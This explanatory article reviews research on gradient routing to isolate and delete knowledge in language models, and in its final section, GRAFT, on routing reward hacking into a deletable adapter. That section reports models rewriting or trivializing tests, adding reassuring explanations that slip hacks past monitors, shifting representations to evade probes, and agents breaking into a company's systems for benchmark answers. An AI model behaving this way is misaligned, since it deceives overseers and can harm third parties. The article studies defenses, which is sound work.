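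When 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, it did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after 965,000 tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067$$

or about 0.7%. On average, it took roughly 150 unlabeled tokens to teach the remaining network as much as one token teaches an ordinary model. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from the missed stories in the ordinary way.

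The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Larger models consistently leaked less across four sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A bigger share of reserved neurons can't explain this trend, because every model had the same number of them, which made up 12.5% of each layer's MLP in the smallest model and about 3% in the largest. However, the trend covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and the team measured leakage without the vocabulary adjustment. If deletion made Spanish words artificially improbable, the true leakage is somewhat higher than these figures.

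### Testing absorption with gradients

Low leakage is what one would expect from absorption, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Shilov and colleagues therefore checked whether unlabeled Spanish stories send stronger gradients to the forget parameters, as the suspected feedback would require. They took a trained SGTM model, turned off all masking and ran new stories through it. For each story they computed the relative gradient norm,

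$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

once with the forget parameters as $\theta$ and once with the retain parameters. Dividing by the size of the parameters makes the two groups comparable even though one is much smaller.

Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters, and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. The forget parameters also got much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. This is the most direct evidence so far for the hypothesis Cloud and colleagues proposed.

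The results for the retain parameters are less clear. Spanish and English stories produced gradients of similar size in these parameters, with English slightly ahead, but the leakage figures indicate that the parameters learned very little from unlabeled Spanish. The team suggests that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For instance, large gradients have little effect if their directions vary from story to story and they mostly cancel out.

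The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels. So the test shows that an established split directs the gradients of later unlabeled examples, but not how a split starts when most labels are missing.

### Biology on Wikipedia

The larger experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens from the English Wikipedia. The team labeled each article with the single topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, treated a random 10% of the other articles as retain examples and left the remaining 90% unlabeled. They didn't add labeling errors on purpose this time, but errors are unavoidable with one topic per article, since an article labeled as medicine can contain plenty of biology.

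The team compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data processed more text on the remaining subjects.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. The team therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ the training compute. They used the curve to calculate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each edited model's loss. The compute penalty is the share of compute that the ordinary model would save, so a penalty of 38% means that it would need 62% of the full compute to reach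 the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The penalty should be high for biology and low for every other subject. SGTM removed the most biology, and it kept more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter, which had discarded articles on them. But its penalty on those subjects was still more than five times the weak filter's. Some of this presumably comes from the intended removal of biology that the labels missed, and some probably comes from damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

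Shilov and colleagues give the penalty on general topics as both 5% and 6% for the same comparison, even within one appendix, and don't explain the difference. Rounding is one possible reason. If an ordinary model could match SGTM with 5.3% less compute, SGTM would need 5.6% more to match the ordinary model, which rounds to 6%. In the appendix, they also describe the 6% as the extra compute needed for the masking operations. But they calculated it from the final loss, so it reflects less learning for the same amount of training, not time spent on masking.

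SGTM seems to use compute less efficiently than filtering, which a developer would probably use instead. An ordinary model would need 95% of its compute to match SGTM on general topics and 110% to match the weak filter, so SGTM is about 14% behind the weak filter in effective compute.

However, SGTM needs much less compute to reach a given loss than the original form of gradient routing. On Wikipedia, the original method's losses at the end of training were similar to those the weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through. The original method also left some layers unmasked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking parameters rather than activations. A closer test is a variant of SGTM that didn't mask the outgoing weights, like $w$ in the example above. It did better on general topics but gave a worse trade-off than full SGTM or either filter, as one would expect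 if those weights were learning biology from forget examples.

The higher biology loss was spread over many words and didn't come from a few extreme failures. The pattern was similar when the team repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare.

An appendix result suggests that most of the biology missing from the SGTM model was never learned, rather than stored in one place and then deleted. Even before deletion, the model had an 85% penalty on biology, meaning it had learned only as much as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. With four times as many reserved neurons and fewer masked weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version comes closer to real localization, but it leaves more biology in the model after deletion.

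### Relearning biology

For the relearning test, the team fine-tuned all the weights on an even mix of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until the loss on biology fell to the ordinary model's level. Each step included about 260,000 biology tokens.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
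| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model had learned biology before the team used RMU to scramble its activations, and its quick recovery suggests that most of this knowledge was still there. By contrast, 92 million tokens is about two thirds of all the biology in the data set. The 25-step difference between SGTM and the weak filter is too small to mean much.

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, and SGTM had ended with a higher loss on general topics than either filtered model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. These checkpoints were about as good on general topics as the finished SGTM model, or slightly worse. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints in the same way.

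SGTM now took about as many relearning steps as the weak filter, and it stayed ahead of the strict filter only for roughly the first 100 steps. General degradation therefore doesn't explain why SGTM resists relearning so much better than RMU, but it may explain the small lead over the weak filter. The SGTM model's biology loss also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's until the two curves met, so some of its biology had evidently been easy to recover.

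Token counts like these are meaningful only within one study. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test with medical text and models of up to a billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens to reach an ordinary model's loss, several hundred times fewer than the filtered Wikipedia models needed. The two studies used different text, models and filters, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the fine-tuning settings that restored each model's medical knowledge fastest.

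Their main result is that training can produce more resistance than filtering alone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step to raise the loss on medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, compared with 0.15 million for filtering plus RMU. But this kind of suppression doesn't localize medical knowledge, so developers have no separate part of the model to inspect or keep for trusted users.

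### Starting the masks later

Cloud and colleagues failed to localize a subject by masking gradients only during fine-tuning. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give a better idea of how late masking can start. They trained six models on Wikipedia in nearly the same way, but began with ordinary training and used SGTM only for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They left the forget parameters in place and measured how far the activations for biology articles were from those for other articles.

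The separation grew with the share of training that used SGTM, mostly between 40% and 60%. A developer could apparently train normally for the first 40% of the run and still get most of the separation. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from general articles, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since those articles contain unlabeled biology.

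The separation also helped when the team applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to the finished models without deleting anything. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost less general knowledge. The loss was about a quarter as large with RMU and one other method, but only somewhat smaller with the third.

Neither Wybitul and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues ran ordinary training after masked training with the forget parameters still in place, so it isn't known whether the biology knowledge would have stayed in them.

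Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied similar masks to mixture-of-experts models that had already finished training. They copied the experts that the router picked much more often for hazardous text than for general text. They let hazardous text update only the copies, and trained the original experts on general text with the copies switched off. They then deleted the copies and used a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained. In one model, Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points.

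After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the edited Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. However, Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterward, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly someone with only the released model could restore the knowledge.

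### Small models, and knowledge instead of goals

The SGTM models are tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related design with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The Wikipedia model was too small to give useful scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so the evidence is limited to its loss. A high loss on biology articles means the model predicts them badly, which doesn't rule out every dangerous use. Shilov and colleagues add that real hazardous material is probably much rarer in training data than biology is on Wikipedia, and that a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

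Biology is also knowledge, not a goal. A topic classifier can label it, and deletion is meant to make the model predict biology articles badly. The experiments with Spanish and biology don't show how a model would behave after losing a disposition such as a tendency to cheat.

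## Removable modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters

The Wikipedia models came in two versions, one with biology and one without. A developer handling several sensitive subjects may want more versions. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could get a model that knows virology but not hacking, a security firm could get the reverse, and the public could get a model that knows neither. With data filtering, every combination needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce every combination from a single run, and tested it on models up to about twenty times the size of the Wikipedia model.

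### Which parts learn from which batch

GRAM adds small groups of neurons to the MLP in every layer, one group for each sensitive subject. A subject's groups in all the layers together form its module. Everything else, including attention and the ordinary MLPs, is the core, which is always on. The output of an MLP layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

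where $E_i$ is the part of module $i$ in that layer, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router. The label on the data determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses afterward.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together while the other modules are off. Every virology batch updates the module, but only a random share also updates the core (30% in the smallest experiment and 50% in the larger ones). Every batch of general text updates the core. On half of the general batches in the smallest experiment and a fifth in the larger ones, the training code also switches on one module at random and updates it.

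GRAM is therefore less strict than SGTM, in which labeled forget examples never changed the retain parameters.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. They fit a curve $L(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$ to these records, where $s$ is the number of training steps. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any given loss. For a model with loss $\ell$, the compute ratio is

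$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the baseline's final loss.

Suppose the curve is $L(s) = 7.5\,s^{-0.1}$ and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its loss is 3.20 halfway through, at step 5,000, and 2.99 at the end. A GRAM model that finishes with a loss of 3.20 therefore has a compute ratio of 0.5, although its loss is only 7% above the baseline's. A ratio above 1 means the model has a lower loss than the baseline. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on everything the developer keeps and 0 on everything removed.

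In the smallest experiment, when the modules had never trained on general text, the model scored 0.98 on such text with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. Switching on a random module for 40% to 80% of general-text batches during training brought both scores to about 0.93. Doing so for every general-text batch made the core depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79.

Letting the core learn from sensitive text more often involves a more direct trade-off. When the core always learned from this text instead of never, the score on general text rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and the score on retained subjects rose from 0.88 to 1.04. But the score on removed subjects also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so isolation became much weaker.

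### Children's stories

The smallest experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million synthetic children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, the team trained five models on filtered data. One saw only the other 44 topics, and the other four each saw those 44 plus one of the topics that had modules.

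GRAM averaged 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on removed topics. The filtered models averaged 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78. DEMix, the older design with a separate expert for each kind of text, scored 0.25 on general stories. Roland and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of a shared core, which forces each expert to learn basic language separately.

The scores behind these averages vary widely by topic. With every module off, Roland and colleagues measured 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on stories about bygone eras. The filtered model's scores were similar, at 0.64 and 0.90. Training on general stories evidently gives a model most of what it needs to predict stories about the past, and removing a module can't remove what the core learns from other text.

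With 20 topics instead of four, scores on general and retained stories stayed about the same. Scores on removed topics rose modestly, as the team expected, because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so learning that format couldn't account for a module's score.

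The team also compared GRAM with two methods other than filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$ and only $A$ and $B$ are trained. The team used a frozen model trained only on general data and trained a separate adapter, or set of added matrices, for each subject. Deleting an adapter restores a model that was never trained on that subject, provided the data was labeled correctly. MaxEnt takes a model trained on all the data and fine-tunes it to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens on unwanted text. A second loss term is meant to preserve the model's other capabilities.

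In the relearning test, the team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. These are the compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
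| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most, but training on half a million tokens restored most of it. GRAM regained far less than MaxEnt, though somewhat more than filtering or LoRA. Filtering needed five training runs to produce its five versions, whereas GRAM and LoRA each used no more training compute than the baseline.

GRAM's lead over filtering on retained subjects is probably not a real advantage. Each training step combined several smaller batches. The baseline's steps mixed general and sensitive text, but at this size the other methods used one kind of text per step. In a single run at 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues found that an ordinary model trained on unfiltered data with one kind of text per step scored only 0.76 on the sensitive subjects. They had compensated in GRAM by sampling sensitive text three or four times as often.

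As with the stories, some subjects were much easier to remove than others. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA's frozen model was never trained on the sensitive data sets and scored about the same, so the high scores on physics and cybersecurity mostly reflect knowledge learned from general text. If a dangerous skill depends mainly on common knowledge, neither GRAM nor filtering can remove it without removing that knowledge too.

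A developer can also partly activate a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number increased, the score on the module's subject rose steadily, while the score on general text stayed flat.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They reported results for the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM's score on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. On general text, GRAM stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

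Resistance to relearning improved even more with model size. At 50 million parameters, retraining on half a million tokens brought GRAM to 1.09 on the removed subjects, better than the baseline. At 5 billion, the same amount of retraining brought it only to 0.45. But the attacker's sample stayed the same size while the baseline's training text grew, so the sample fell from about 22% of that text on a subject for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model would presumably do better.

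GRAM's score on virology, the retained subject, was near 1 at the smaller sizes but jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters. The jump is misleading because the team had switched to mixed training steps for this run but kept the extra sampling meant to compensate for unmixed ones. They expect the score would have been close to filtering's 1.01 with ordinary sampling.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though their scores are lower. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters means that the model does as well on those subjects as an ordinary model of that size after 42% of its training. That much training takes over 4,000 times the compute of the entire 50-million-parameter run, because both the model and its data are about a hundred times larger. The lower scores mean that larger models make a smaller share of the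 baseline's progress without the sensitive data. Whether the remaining ability is dangerous depends on its absolute level, and the team measured only loss, not success at any dangerous task.

In the comments on a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal still helps once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it while in use. The reply is mainly about a user who puts a large amount of virology in the prompt. A company that hosts the model could notice this and step in, and supplying millions of tokens costs more than using knowledge the model already has. If the company releases the weights, it cannot notice or step in when people run the model themselves.

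### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, and it is simpler to add to an existing model. The type of module doesn't seem to matter much. In a test at 100 million parameters, the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and LoRA's adapters as small MLPs, and the scores depended almost entirely on the training procedure.

If modules combine freely, four of them give sixteen versions of a model from one training run. GRAM lost less performance than LoRA when several modules were on together, though neither had trained this way. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 with only the virology module on to 0.95 with all four on, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78. On general text, GRAM's score fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and LoRA's from 0.95 to 0.76. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

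Filtering, LoRA and GRAM also differed when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the team hid the labels on a random half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabeled text as general. GRAM turned on all its modules for unlabeled text and updated all the weights, so absorption could draw each subject toward its own module. The team also made the modules much smaller for this test. On removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and the other two methods scored 0.85.

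Relearning narrowed GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. GRAM went from 0.60 to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 because its model had already learned the subjects from unlabeled text. Hiding labels at random is also an easy case. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology written as fiction, and a module that never gets labeled examples of such text may not absorb it.

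### A mask for every source

Separate modules are practical for four subjects, but not for millions of documents that someone might later ask to have removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a method for this case at about the same time as GRAM. Each MLP layer in their models, called NULLs, has a shared backbone of 500 neurons and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random number generator, seeded with the title of a Wikipedia article, picks 100 sinks that are active whenever the model trains on that article.

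The backbone receives every gradient unmasked, so the separation depends on interference between articles. Suppose a fact appears in only one article. Each time the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both move toward predicting the fact. Before the article comes up again, all the other articles change the backbone and interfere with what it learned, but only about one in 80 of them uses any given sink. The fact therefore builds up faster in the sinks. Once the sinks predict it well, little error remains to train the backbone on it.

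Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model then failed on facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept facts that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without the article. Separately, they removed the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning on part of the books then brought back the rest no faster than it taught them to a model that had never seen the books, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks and an ordinary model averaged 55.5%, so there was no measurable loss in general performance.

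These tests switched the sinks off but left their weights in place. That works for a company that hosts its own model, but one that releases the weights would have to delete the sinks. Each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's sinks would remove only about one of any other article's hundred neurons per layer, but a hundred such deletions would remove about 72% of the pool of sink neurons. The method also requires sources to be defined at training time, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that span sources.

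### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Jin and colleagues applied their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), to finished mixture-of-experts models, whereas GRAM and NULLs have to be in place before pretraining. REX copies eight experts in each layer and scales down the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, so that the originals compete less with their copies.

A short round of training follows, on about 270 million tokens for biology in Qwen3.5 and 12 million for cybersecurity. Attention, embeddings and the other weights that every token uses stay frozen. The masks keep hazardous text from updating the original experts and general text from updating the copies, but both kinds of text update the router. The code switches the copies off on general text by setting their routing scores to minus infinity before the router picks its experts. The originals therefore handle general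 text without the copies, and the hazardous knowledge in them fades because nothing reinforces it.

After this training, the router has to make the choice without a mask, so Jin and colleagues add two loss terms to prepare it. The first trains the router to give the copies most of the weight on hazardous tokens and almost none on general tokens. The second pushes the copies' scores on general tokens below the selection cutoff. In the biology experiments, the copies' share of the weight on hazardous tokens rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

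The word "relocation" is a little misleading. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, the team set the copies' learning rate to zero. Those copies learned nothing new and kept the knowledge they started with, while the originals lost some of theirs.

The originals didn't lose most of it, however. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

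| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Light RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies deleted, then light RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after fine-tuning without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| The same, with the copies present during fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

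Deleting the copies removed about a third of the above-chance accuracy in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and a sixth in Gemma 4. Scrambling activations with RMU removed most of the rest. The copies still matter, since putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, before the cleanup, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score.

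The fifth row is the one that applies to released weights, because an outsider wouldn't have the copies. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed, nearly doubled Qwen3.5's accuracy. Much of this gain probably came from knowledge that RMU had only suppressed. With RMU alone, accuracy reached a higher level, 78.8%, so the deletion gave some lasting protection.

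Removing a module seems to lower general performance only slightly, but it lowers performance on related subjects much more. Qwen3.5's accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in a standard knowledge test dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the other subjects dropped from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that drop.

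### Instruction tuning

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions and answers, then usually training it further with human or automatic feedback. Roland and colleagues did neither with GRAM, and they don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, hadn't used GRAM in any production model when it announced the results and wasn't sure it ever would.

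The first difficulty in instruction tuning is deciding which modules should be on. If they are all off, the core learns to follow instructions, but the modules have adapted to an earlier core and may no longer work well with it. If they are all on, the core may come to depend on them, as the story model did when a module was on for every general batch. Tuning each combination of modules separately would avoid both problems, but four modules would require sixteen runs. Perhaps the most natural choice is to continue GRAM's routing, with a subject label on each instruction. These labels would be harder to assign than in pretraining, because a single conversation can mix virology with ordinary chemistry, programming and advice.

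The closest evidence comes from REX. Jin and colleagues put the copies back into the cleaned models and fine-tuned all the weights on instructions, without using masks. They measured how much accuracy fell when they deleted the copies, both before and after this fine-tuning. In biology, the drop shrank from 48.4 to 38.9 points in Qwen3.5, from 32.3 to 23.6 in Intern-S2 and from 37.4 to 35.1 in Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, it held steady or grew. Much of the separation can therefore persist without the masks, at least through 250 million tokens of supervised fine-tuning. But REX has a router that can keep sending hazardous tokens to the copies, and GRAM has nothing comparable. Jin and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning.

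For NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty during later training to preserve the separation, but they haven't tried it. A way to preserve separation would matter for goals as well as knowledge. GRAM's modules hold subjects such as virology, which a model learns mainly from pretraining text. Developers shape dispositions, such as refusing a request or avoiding shortcuts, largely in later training stages, so a module meant to hold a disposition would have to work during those stages.

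## Routing reward hacking into parameters that are later deleted

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This can teach models to reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. A coding model may rewrite the tests so that any program passes them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let models learn to reward hack, confined most of that learning to a small set of new parameters, and then deleted those parameters. They call the method GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning).

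Reward hacking is common in current models, though the rates vary a lot between models and tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that seven AI agents took optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. Prompting the agents to use valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, yet *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users found in earlier ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions that agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, a more serious incident that some people attribute to reward hacking.

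### Why penalties can teach undetected cheating

The obvious remedy is a monitor, a program or second model that flags cheating so the trainer can subtract points. Wong and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that could cheat on programming problems by redefining the function that ran the tests. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it.

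Suppose the monitor gets a random 10% of cases wrong. A hack gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 the 10% of the time it passes undetected, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it averages $0.5 + 1.05 - 0.3 = 1.25$. Honest attempts therefore get more reward on average than hacks, despite the monitor's errors.

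Now suppose the monitor's errors follow a pattern, and it never flags a hack that comes with a reassuring explanation. Such a hack earns 3.5 every time, so training will reinforce it once the model produces one. Something like this happened when Wong and colleagues used a language model as the monitor. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in monitored ones. Simulated monitors with random errors prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

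When the monitor was a probe, the model first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later in training, the model's internal representations also shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Penalizing flagged attempts can therefore change how the model represents the concept that the monitor is meant to detect. Dropping those attempts from training instead prevented this shift, but the model could still learn the hacks that the probe missed.

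Penalties sometimes work. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark that used the same loophole, a penalty based on a probe prevented hacking in all three runs. The probe was trained on examples of that loophole, and developers won't have such examples for a hack they haven't seen. GRAFT is meant for monitors that miss some hacks. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties led to undetected cheating, but they didn't measure how often that happens in practice.

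### How GRAFT divides the updates

GRAFT starts from a finished language model and freezes its weights. It adds two small groups of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to the MLP in every layer. Their output weights start at zero, so they have no effect at first. In the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and together they added about 0.7% to the model's parameter count.

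During training, the model attempts tasks with both adapters on. The monitor reads each attempt and flags suspected cheating, but doesn't change the reward. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the forget adapter. Ward and colleagues double the gradient for flagged attempts. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would get about half the usual reinforcement, so the monitor would in effect impose a mild penalty.

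GRAFT also includes deployment-configuration updates, which the paper calls anchor updates. They change only the retain adapter and normally use a separate set of tasks that don't allow cheating. At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

To decide how strongly to reinforce an attempt, GRAFT uses a group-relative advantage. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

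$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average reward used to calculate advantages. Cheating tends to earn more reward, so including flagged attempts would give the remaining attempts negative advantages on average, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid.

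One of the paper's toy environments asks simple questions, such as the color of a banana. A correct answer earns 1 point. To simulate a mistake in the reward, it also adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of them except "indeed". The table shows the advantages for one group of four answers with no intervention, with a penalty of 2 for each flagged answer, and with GRAFT.

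| Answer | Reward | Flagged | No intervention | Penalty | GRAFT | GRAFT updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 0.42 | 0.92 | −0.12 | Both adapters |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | 0.65 | −0.57 | 0.12 | Forget adapter |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.12 | Both adapters |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.72 | −1.35 | −2.26 | Forget adapter |

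With the penalty, answers with "indeed" have the highest advantage, but only narrowly. The gap widens once flagged answers no longer appear. In a group split evenly between plain answers and answers with "indeed", the standard deviation is only 0.05, so plain answers get an advantage of −1 and answers with "indeed" get +1.

GRAFT's column also looks unpromising, because routing alone doesn't stop the retain adapter from learning "indeed". The plain answer has a slightly negative advantage, "indeed" has a positive one, and both update the retain adapter.

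But suppose the model has already learned to say "actually", and a group contains three answers with "actually" and one with "indeed". All four earn 1.1, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't favor "indeed". With the penalty, "indeed" would have an advantage of 1.73 in the same group. GRAFT lets the model keep using a hack that the monitor can detect, so there is little to gain from finding another.

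### Countdown with editable tests

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played Countdown, a game in which the player combines a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model received a solution file and a test file, and it had to return both. It got full reward if its solution passed the tests it returned. It could cheat in three ways:

- replace the tests with one that always passes
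- remove the check that the solution uses each number once
- change the numbers or the target to make the problem easier.

The monitor flagged every trivial test and nothing else. The model was first fine-tuned briefly so that it would reliably find the hacks during reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, it cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

With no intervention, the model used trivial tests in most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty, it stopped using trivial tests but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags might have concluded that the penalized model never cheated.

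The model trained with GRAFT used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. In a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. An appendix table gives the rates as 79.2% and 60.2%, a gap of 19 points, and Ward and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the 16-point figure.

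When both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the routing made the deletion effective. Training only on the programming problems that GRAFT used for its deployment-configuration updates did not teach the model to cheat, but it only slightly improved the model's Countdown play.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks: repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, and answering three kinds of short question. Half the prompts in each task allowed a hack, and the monitor missed some kinds of hack. When the team penalized or filtered out the flagged attempts, the model still cheated, but almost always in ways the monitor missed. The model cheated least when trained with GRAFT, which still improved its performance on the tasks.

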